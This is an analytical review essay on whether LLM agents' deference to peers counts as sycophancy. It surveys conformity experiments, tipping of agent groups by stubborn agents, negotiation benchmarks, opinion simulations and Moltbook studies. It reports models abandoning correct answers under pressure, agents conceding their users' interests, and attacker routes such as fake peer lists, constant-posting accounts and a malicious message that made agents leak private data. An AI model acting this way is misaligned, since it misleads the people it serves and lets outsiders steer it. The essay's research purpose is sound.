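An interviewer, apparently not Isabella's neighbour, asked her whether she liked literature. The question was leading, so if she said yes to please somebody, it was probably the interviewer. Wanting to please her neighbour could explain why she accepted the proposal, but it doesn't by itself explain why she later said she liked literature.

Retrieval may explain why the agent's polite agreement lasted, since the model could simply have continued from a stored note that the agent was interested in literature. Memory-induced sycophancy carries a user's opinion into later answers in much the same way. Sycophancy could still explain why the agent accepted the suggestion in the first place.

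Persuasion competes more directly with sycophancy as an explanation, and Cau and Pansanella prefer it for their debates. A persuaded agent changes its view because it thinks the argument is good. But agents also give way when nobody offers an argument, so persuasion cannot explain every case.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A model playing a hospitable cafe owner may accept every suggestion because the character would. In that case, the model is just playing an obliging character as asked. The best evidence against this explanation is that agents with quite different personas behave the same way. GATSim's travellers hardly ever turned down a proposal, whatever personality their designers had given them. If a grumpy version of Isabella still agreed to the reading, that would be better evidence of sycophancy than the original Isabella's agreement.

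Hu and Qu's main experiment raises a further doubt about whether agents respond to their peers at all or only to the text. They gave multiple-choice questions to six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, inserted a block of text, and asked the questions again. The text asserted the model's own most plausible wrong answer, usually in six lines, and the researchers varied who appeared to be speaking.

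| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

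An expert panel made the wrong answer more influential, but adding ordinary speakers did not. A retrieved reference had as much influence as the panel, even though a reference has no feelings to protect. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat repeated assertions as evidence. If so, much of what looks like agreeing with peers is poor judgement about evidence, and the second premise fails in those cases.

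Some of the effect found when no speaker is named could still be ordinary sycophancy. If the line "The answer is B" appears in the user's message, the model may take it as the user's own claim. The researchers argue against the model inferring a hidden speaker, partly because text in a "corrupted log" still overturned 67.7% of correct answers, but they did not test a version that attributed the answer to the user.

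Other work finds signs of deference that is closer to trying to please others. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) designed some tasks in which participants aim for accuracy and others in which they have reason to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models showed normative as well as informational conformity. Because the tasks supplied the social motive, the results show that models can respond to such a motive, but not that it was present in Isabella's conversations.

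Recent evidence from larger models suggests that they defer to peers because they treat peers' answers as information, rather than to please them. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but more in its informational setting than in its normative one. The models moved readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones, and ten other participants often had no more influence than five. An agent trying to please a group should care less about how plausible the group's answer is. If Isabella defers in the same way, she would accept a suggested reading at a party more easily than a proposal that clashed with everything in her persona.

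### Users and peers in training and tests

One objection to treating users and peers as interchangeable is that people rate a model's replies to users, but nobody rewards it for pleasing a peer in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues looked for a reward for pleasing users in preference-training datasets. In pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Similarly, 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. These differences are reliable but small. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing, although the models did this far more often than people did.

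Cheng and colleagues also rewrote users' messages in the third person, so that the model judged somebody else's conduct. In posts where Reddit readers had found the writer at fault, GPT-4o had validated the writer 76 percentage points more often than people did, and the rewriting reduced this gap to 32 points. Much of the validation therefore depended on the person being the user, which is evidence that the model does not treat all parties alike. But a substantial gap remained, and GPT-4o became slightly more likely to accept the framing of these posts, so a third party gets some of the same treatment.

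The labels on peers matter too. Group identity altered conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests, and Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found a large effect of expertise in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*. They gave four models yes/no questions and told them that friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from nine experts and 16% when it came from nine language models. On moral questions the rates were 63.9% and 38.7%, although the models also made more errors of their own on these. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

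In a second test, one person and one language model disagreed. Models that changed their answer moved towards the person in 81% to 95% of cases when the person was an expert, depending on the type of question, but in only 28% to 40% when the person was a friend. A neighbour is more like a friend than an expert, so these results would not lead us to expect Isabella's ready agreement.

These differences are weaker evidence against the third premise than they look. People flatter their employers more than their colleagues, but both count as flattery, and the dictionary sense of "sycophancy" even implies that status should matter. An expert's answer is also better evidence, so a model may follow experts more often without trying to please them. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts also introduce the experts' answer with the words "I asked 9 domain experts", so the user may seem to endorse that answer,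 and the model could be agreeing with the user.

A habit can also appear in settings where training did not reward it. Ye and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), in whose work training to seek users' approval in simple interactions generalised to more strategic ways of earning reward. This makes it plausible that deference to users spreads to peers, but does not show that it does.

### Peer rankings in *Too Polite to Disagree*

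*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which users and peers both matter. It appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and as a poster at SIGdial 2026, a conference on dialogue systems. The preprint and poster are the same work, with the same title, eight authors and main result.

A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters each judged whether the user was correct. They then saw one another's verdicts and could revise their own over several rounds. The researchers used three measures of sycophancy, all concerned with agreement with the user:

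- The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the agent endorses the user's wrong answer.
- Stance-change sycophancy is the same share among questions where the agent had given a different answer when asked without the user's view.
- Confident sycophancy is the average probability that the agent puts on endorsing the user in those same cases.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions alone and chooses the user's wrong answer on 10 of them. It then agrees with the user on those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 28%, but its stance-change sycophancy is 18/90, or 20%, because agreeing with an answer it had already chosen is not a change of stance.

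The poster by Kasprova and colleagues describes the 90 cases as ones where the agent "privately disagrees", which is a little strong. An agent that guessed B without much confidence has hardly rejected the user's C, and it may change its mind when asked to consider C on its own. The two questions also take different forms, since one asks for a choice among four letters and the other for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A model biased towards the word "correct" would therefore look sycophantic. Asking the model to judge the same answer without attributing it to a user would help distinguish sycophancy from these other explanations.

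The researchers ranked the six models by their sycophancy on separate questions. They repeated the discussions and told each agent how sycophantic its peers were, using labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. With the most effective ranking, which came from testing each model alone, the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than without labels. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. According to the poster, the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 points. The same ranking improved accuracy by 14 points on 15 new subjects.

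Agents also changed whom they followed when the discussions included labels. Without labels, 21% of the Llama-3B model's changes of answer matched what Llama-8B had said in the previous round. With labels, the share fell to 10%. This is only a rough measure of influence, because with two possible verdicts, any change of answer matches every peer who already held the new verdict. Still, an agent that agreed only to please its peers should have followed them regardless of how reliable they were, so the shift suggests that agents were partly treating their peers' answers as evidence.

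The remedy probably looks more effective than it is, because the user was always wrong and anything that made agents more suspicious of the user would raise accuracy. The added text made them more suspicious by explaining that a sycophantic agent tends to validate "the user's incorrect stance". Random labels with similar wording also generally reduced sycophancy, though by less than the real rankings. Testing discussions in which the user is sometimes right would show how much of the gain comes from knowing which peers to trust.

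Kasprova and colleagues distinguish agreement with a user from conformity to peers, but their discussions show how the first can lead to the second. A peer that gives in to the user reports the user's error as its own verdict, and other agents may then adopt that verdict. In Smallville, a resident who obeyed a user's "inner voice" could similarly pass on the user's wish to neighbours who had never heard the voice.

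### Three ways to classify deference

One option is to treat deference to peers as a subtype of sycophancy. Some researchers already use the word this way, and Kasprova and colleagues cite a study of "cross-agent sycophancy" in debates. This classification leads to the useful prediction that a model trained to disagree with users will also disagree with peers. But it assumes that sycophancy is a single thing. Ye and colleagues report that researchers could separate sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise inside models and adjust each independently. If these are distinct, agreeing with a peer may well be distinct from both.

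Another option is to call deference to peers conformity and treat it as separate from sycophancy, as Bajaj and Tiganj do. This works for experiments in which a model sees a list of other participants' answers. It fits Isabella's case poorly, because a single neighbour made the proposal to her and there may have been no group to conform to. Bito and colleagues' analysis also suggests that informational and normative conformity may involve different internal mechanisms, so conformity might not be a single thing either.

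In the third classification, sycophancy and deference to peers are two cases of a wider susceptibility to social influence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) takes this view in passing, grouping both as shifts towards opinions presented in a model's input. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue for it at length and call conformity "scaled sycophancy". They measured how often 15 models gave in to one authoritative user and to three agreeing agents. Models that gave in more often to the user tended to give in more often to the agents, but the relationship accounted for only 31% of the variation. This correlation might also arise without any shared social mechanism, if less capable models do badly on both tests.

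Zhang and Chen looked inside three models for a "compliance subspace", a direction in which pressure from the user and pressure from other agents both push a model's internal activity. They reduced that activity to two dimensions and found that the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. In one model, though, user pressure moved the activity mainly along one axis and agent pressure mainly along the other. The researchers count these shifts as similar because the angle between them was less than 90 degrees, which is a generous standard.

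Their rule for when a model gives in looks more impressive than it is. It compares a social signal S with an information signal I, where L is the score the model gives an answer before choosing:

S = L(wrong, with pressure) − L(wrong, without pressure)

I = L(right, without pressure) − L(wrong, without pressure)

The model is supposed to give in when S is greater than I. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

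S − I = L(wrong, with pressure) − L(right, without pressure)

The condition holds when the wrong answer under pressure scores higher than the right answer did without pressure. Since a model tends to choose the answer with the highest score, meeting the condition is nearly the same as giving in. The boundaries that Zhang and Chen fitted to the two signals classified 73% to 90% of cases correctly, but their accuracy is little evidence that users and peers influence models through the same mechanism.

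For factual questions, the evidence still best fits a wider susceptibility to suggestion, as long as this is not taken to be mainly social. Hu and Qu's models abandoned most of the same answers when no speaker was visible, and the rate then rose or fell depending on the source. Sycophancy towards users and deference to peers would be separate additions to that general tendency. But such a broad category is little help in predicting which source an agent will follow. None of these studies makes the comparison for tastes, so whether Isabella's answer counts as sycophantic currently depends on how sycophancy is defined.

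### One suggestion under four labels

An experiment could make the choice less arbitrary by giving an agent the same suggestion from different sources. A researcher would start copies of Isabella from one saved state and add this sentence at the same point in their prompts: "English literature is rewarding, and a Shakespeare reading would suit the party." The researcher would attribute it to the user in one prompt, and in the others to a neighbour with no special knowledge of books, a leaflet on the counter, or Isabella's own notes. One more copy would get the sentence without a source, and another would not get it at all.

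A separate interviewer would then ask each copy to rate how much she likes literature from 1 to 5, and would ask a reversed question as a check. Each result would need many runs. The figures below are invented and show increases over the copy that saw no suggestion.

| User | Peer | Document | Own memory | What the result would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The agent defers to whoever takes part in the conversation, which supports treating deference to peers as a subtype of sycophancy |
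| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The effect is specific to users, so sycophancy towards them says little about peers |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Peers have an influence of their own, which supports a separate category |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | The agent accepts assertions in its prompt from any source, a susceptibility wider than social influence |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | The agent treats the note as part of its character, so retrieval or role-play is the better explanation |

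A real result would probably mix these patterns. If the shifts were 1.5 for the user, 1 for the peer and 0.7 for the leaflet, the sensible reading would be that general susceptibility accounts for about 0.7, a peer adds 0.3 to that, and a user adds 0.5 more than a peer does. The copy that saw the sentence without a source would show whether the leaflet itself had added anything.

An agent also has more reason to trust some labels than others. A user may have the authority to change Isabella's character, and her own notes are legitimate evidence of what she likes, but a neighbour's proposal usually is not. A large effect of memory would therefore not be a fault in itself. For a fairer comparison, the researcher could add a factual question on which none of the four sources has special knowledge. Putting all the labels in the same part of the prompt would keep the user's turn from having an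 advantage, but a further run should use the real user's turn because training would have rewarded agreement there.

Even if the user and the peer shifted the agent's stated preferences equally, that would not show that the agent was trying to please either. The researcher should therefore vary what each source hopes to hear. In half the runs, the neighbour would add that he is keen on the reading, and in the other half that he would rather play cards. If Isabella's rating rose only when he was keen, the case for sycophancy would be strong. If it rose equally in both, she would be following the suggestion regardless of his wishes. In another set of runs, a group of neighbours could make the same proposal, to test whether agreement among peers has more effect than one neighbour's suggestion.

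Training offers another way to test whether deference to peers is a form of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of replies, favouring replies that did not validate users when people would not have. On requests for advice, the model had validated users 59 points more often than people, and after training it did so 12 points less often. It also gave fewer vague answers, but it accepted users' framing almost as much as before. A researcher could give the original and retrained models the same persona and have a neighbour propose the Shakespeare reading to each. If the retrained Isabella also became harder to persuade, without becoming negative about everything, user sycophancy and deference to peers would probably share a cause. If she resisted users but still took up her neighbours' interests, developers would need a different remedy for deference to peers.

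## When the shift is a safety problem

A shift in preference becomes a safety problem when someone relies on the old preference. A developer may rely on a model's trained values persisting when many copies of the model talk to one another. Someone who sends an agent to buy a bicycle relies on it to keep seeking a low price. A ministry that forecasts opinion with simulated citizens relies on them to disagree about as much as real citizens do. By contrast, if Isabella says she likes literature because a neighbour suggested a Shakespeare reading, nobody is worse off, whether or not her answer counts as sycophancy. The damage depends on what the agents can do without human approval and how soon people notice the shift.

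### How a group settles on a view its members disfavour

In their preprint on collective misalignment, De Marzo and colleagues replaced the arbitrary letters of the earlier experiment with 100 pairs of opposed positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They tested nine models in groups of 50 agents, with one model per group. The procedure was otherwise the same as with the letters, and the agents had no memory.

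Unlike k and z, these positions matter to a model's answer, so the formula needs a term for the model's own lean, h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

As before, β is the majority force and m is A's lead as a share of the group. P is the probability that the agent picks position A, and a positive h means a lean towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1 (invented values). When the group is evenly split, an agent picks A about 60% of the time. When 45 of the 50 agents support B, an agent picks A only about 6% of the time. This is less than the 10% of the group that still supports A, so A's support shrinks further, even though every agent leans towards A. B tends to gain support once it has more than about 30 supporters, while A recovers if B has fewer.

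A stronger lean prevents this. If h is 0.4, an agent that sees 45 supporters of B still picks A about 17% of the time, so A's support grows back. For any β above 1, a group can get stuck on the position it disfavours only if

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27.

In groups running on Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the outcome on one topic but not on another. Groups that started evenly split consistently came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 to 40 agents started out supporting biological sex classification, some runs ended with the group supporting it, and with 45, nearly all did. On energy, the Gemma groups returned to renewables from every starting point. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

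By this criterion, Gemma could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs, a small Gemini model on about 60% and GPT-5 mini on about 30%. To test this, the researchers started groups with about 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 random pairs per model. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered.

### Tipping a group with stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. With 35 of these stubborn agents alongside 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group moved to biological sex classification and stayed there after the removal. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on the group's position on energy.

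The new position lasted even though no agent could remember the stubborn agents. Each agent still saw that nearly all the others supported biological sex classification, so it chose the same, and the others then saw its choice. An agent questioned without the list of others' opinions would presumably have returned to its usual lean. Deleting a memory might restore Isabella's earlier answer, but these agents have no memories, so restoring the group's earlier position would require changing the opinions they see.

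Thirty-five stubborn agents make up 41% of the combined group, which is not a small minority. The preprint says that fewer than 10% can sometimes be enough, and links such low thresholds to pairs deep inside the region where groups get stuck. But judging from its equations, low thresholds appear to occur where the majority force is weak. If the model has no lean, about 3 stubborn agents can tip 50 others when β is 1.3, but it takes about 10 when β is 2 and 16 when β is 3. A lean against the stubborn agents' position raises the number, to about 15 in the worked example, where β is 2 and h is 0.1. Strong conformity therefore makes a consensus harder to overturn, whether it is good or bad.

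An attacker might not need many agents, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, and a few accounts that post constantly could look like a majority. The researchers also suggest that someone could show a single agent a made-up list of peers to get it to take a position it would otherwise reject.

The word "misalignment" makes the results sound worse than they are. The researchers use it whenever a group ends up opposed to the position the model usually prefers, even when the choice is between pizza and pasta. Many of the other choices are contested political questions with no agreed right answer. The agents only had to name a position, and none had to refuse a harmful request.

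The set-up also favoured conformity. The agents saw two phrases without context, along with everyone else's choice. The researchers turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that had it, and Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning roughly halved conformity to unlabelled peers. Changing the prompt's wording preserved the S-shaped curve but could move a pair into or out of the region where groups get stuck. The mechanism is therefore better established than the percentages. The effect of group size is also unsettled. The majority force held steady or rose slightly as these groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, but in the letter experiment it weakened in larger groups for most models.

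### When an agent's principal loses

Suppose a scheduling agent's principal, the person it acts for, tells it that she dislikes early meetings, and a colleague's agent proposes one at 8 a.m. If her agent accepts, she has one meeting she didn't want. If it also stores a note that she is happy to meet early, it will pursue the wrong aim in later negotiations. The second failure is closer to Isabella's case, but the available experiments mostly test the first.

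Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* specifies the principal's preferences in advance. In its calendar task, the agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each time slot, and the other side's scores are the reverse. In its marketplace task, a buyer's agent knows the highest price its user would pay, and the seller's agent has a private minimum. The benchmark scores the result by the share of the available value that the user gets. For a purchase, this is

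(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $95 scores 5/40, or about 0.13.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents almost always reached a deal, but in the marketplace they scored at or near zero, meaning their users paid close to their limit. They did better with calendars. Telling the agents to work hard for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on calendars and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

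A second score compares each of the agent's steps with what a competent representative would have done, such as checking the calendar or making a counter-offer. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both scores in 95% of marketplace tasks, which could be due to deference or carelessness. The other three models negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of them and still got poor results, which looks more like a lack of skill.

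The agents may also have misunderstood what a spending limit is for. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), simulated buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. Such a buyer treats the most its user would pay as the amount its user wants to pay. Some weaker models with low budgets made the opposite mistake and kept demanding reductions after the seller had stated its minimum price. Deference would not predict this, since a deferential buyer should accept the stated minimum. Researchers could separate deference from a misread budget by offering the same prices on a fixed list, without a seller.

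Such tests also need a standard for a good deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, specifies what the agent should maximise and compares its behaviour with the theoretical equilibrium. This distinguishes value the agent gives to the other side from value it destroys, for instance by delaying. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to negotiate in six settings, including both of Microsoft's tasks.

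Giving way can be acceptable, because the principal may want it. Microsoft acknowledges that its score ignores the damage that pushing hard for a meeting time could do to a valuable relationship with a senior executive. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one participant told his agent that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". He may have preferred to pay a higher price than to get a reputation for bargaining.

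*Project Deal* is the most realistic of these experiments. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, then let agents trade for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

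Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of these versions, it randomly gave some participants the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying (the median price was $12). Yet participants rated the deals equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 is the fair midpoint). Haiku did not necessarily defer, since Opus may simply have bargained better. But the results show that users can lose money without noticing, so their complaints would be a poor way to detect deference.

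None of these experiments tested whether agents changed their idea of what their users wanted. Microsoft treats each task as a separate encounter, so a concession in one negotiation cannot carry over to the next. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence that it could. The researchers gave agents in a simulated social network either the persona or the accumulated memory of another agent. Across twenty pairs, each kind of swap moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having slightly more effect. An agent's memory can therefore affect its behaviour as much as its persona does. But the researchers replaced an agent's entire memory, and a single note about early meetings would presumably have much less effect.

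A researcher could test the second failure by asking the scheduling agent what its user prefers before and after it negotiates with the colleague's agent. The next day, a different agent could offer it a choice between 8 a.m. and 11 a.m. If the scheduling agent chose 8 a.m. more often than in a control run without the first negotiation, it would have started to treat the colleague's preference as its user's.

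Agents can also harm a principal without their preferences changing. In an earlier test that Microsoft describes, one malicious message got agents in a network to disclose private data and pass the message on. An agent may do this while still reporting its user's wishes correctly, so a test of stated preferences would miss it.

### Simulated voters who come to agree

When agents stand in for the public, too much agreement can distort a forecast without harming any particular user. Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, simulated German opinion on ending approvals for new combustion-engine cars from 2035. They used GPT-4o mini to run 514 agents, each based on a real survey respondent and given 57 attributes. Each agent started from its respondent's answer on a 1-to-6 scale, where 6 is the strongest support.

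The simulation had 16 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year. In every round, the agents saw the distribution of support in Germany and in their own state, as well as their own recent answers, and then answered again. Their instructions were to treat their original answer as an important anchor and change it only for a clear reason. Even without news events, many agents with middling support moved to 6. The movement was strongest with a German prompt that introduced the agents in neutral political terms. With the equivalent English prompt, the final answers spread more evenly across 4, 5 and 6.

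The study cannot establish that other agents' opinions caused the shift, as the researchers claim, because no run left out the support figures. GPT-4o mini may lean towards climate policy and move its characters' answers that way when asked repeatedly. The questions also seem to differ. The survey measured willingness to vote for a party that backs the policy, but the simulation prompt in the appendix asks how strongly the agent supports the policy itself. Someone can favour a policy without voting on it, so some of the shift may come from the change of question.

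One agent, based on a 65-year-old woman, raised its support from 2 to 4 and then lowered it to 3 in the last round. In its explanation, it mentioned that 73.1% of people in its state supported the policy, which "may influence my perception of its acceptability". This shows that the figure was in the prompt, but not that it influenced the agent, whose support fell that round. Showing some agents the true figures, some the reverse and some none would be more informative. If support rose equally in all three conditions, conformity would not be the cause.

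Either cause would mislead someone who used the simulation as a forecast. A ministry might conclude that publishing polls would win over doubtful drivers, even though the model caused the change in the simulation. Torkayesh and colleagues warn against treating the output as the beliefs of real citizens. They also acknowledge that results vary substantially with the prompt, and that their agents never talk to each other directly.

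Running a simulation several times would not remove this bias. Alisch and colleagues criticise the field for relying on single runs, and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable across ten runs of the same 50-agent world. But if a model agrees too readily, all ten runs will contain the same error. Only a comparison with people can expose it. Alisch and colleagues cite earlier work that made this comparison and found excessive consensus among agents.

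### The benefits of deference

Agents that never deferred would also cause problems. If 50 agents have to use the same file format and two formats are equally good, agreeing matters more than each agent keeping its first choice. The letter experiment showed that following the majority can produce this agreement without a leader. Its lead author, Giordano De Marzo, described majority-following as only "a basic ingredient of coordination" in Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026). Following the majority does not give agents a way to divide work or reason about each other's intentions.

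Conformity can also strengthen a model's trained values. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, an agent facing an evenly split group picks the favoured position about 60% of the time, but a group that starts evenly split will usually end up with nearly 99% of its agents supporting that position. Conformity can therefore make a group more reliable than its members, although it can also trap the group on the wrong side. The outcome depends on which side has the early majority, so a developer who controls how a group starts has some protection.

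Peers also correct mistakes, as they did in the KAIROS quiz, and an agent trained to ignore them would lose those corrections. It would be better for agents to weigh a peer's evidence but defer to their user on the user's own preferences. For example, the scheduling agent should believe a colleague who says the meeting room is free at 8 a.m., but not one who says its user likes mornings.

Some measurements of drift are also reassuring. Atif and colleagues found 2 to 6% drift in values, though their prompts discouraged change. Many of the more worrying results come from experiments in which the agents' choices had no consequences. De Marzo told Dolan that the letter experiment had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and he expects that goals or rewards would make coordination easier. Easier coordination would help agents agree on a file format, but could also lead them to agree on something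 harmful.

### What agents do on Moltbook

Microsoft's benchmark, the German simulation and the experiments with opinion pairs are all laboratory work. *Project Deal* involved real goods, but only among colleagues and only for a week. The evidence from a deployed system comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, where agents post, comment and vote while people watch.

Agents there seem to influence each other very little. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared what agents posted before and after commenting on a post. Their later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than their earlier ones, and the result was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Agents' posts did not become more similar to their own most upvoted posts either.

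*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents. Among agents active for at least a week, the similarity between their declared personas and their writing fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But pairing texts with random personas gave a median of 0.491, so the match was close to chance from the start. Agents' posts also matched their personas less closely after their most upvoted post, which the researchers interpret as drift caused by social reward. Since the match was already weakening over time, it would probably have been lower in later posts even without the upvotes. Li and colleagues handled this better by shuffling the votes among each agent's posts, and found that real votes had no more effect than shuffled ones.

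The agents still sounded agreeable, and *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they hardly ever argue. Their sycophantic tone persisted when the platform changed its instructions, so the study attributes it to the underlying models. An agent can evidently sound as obliging as Isabella and keep writing about the same things.

However, Moltbook gives agents few opportunities for exchanges like Isabella's. In Feng and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of posts received no comments, and replies to replies were rare. An agent reading one post among thousands is under less pressure than Isabella, whose neighbour was waiting for an answer. These studies also measured what agents posted and didn't ask them what they liked before and after a conversation, so an agent could have adopted a neighbour's interest without the data showing it.
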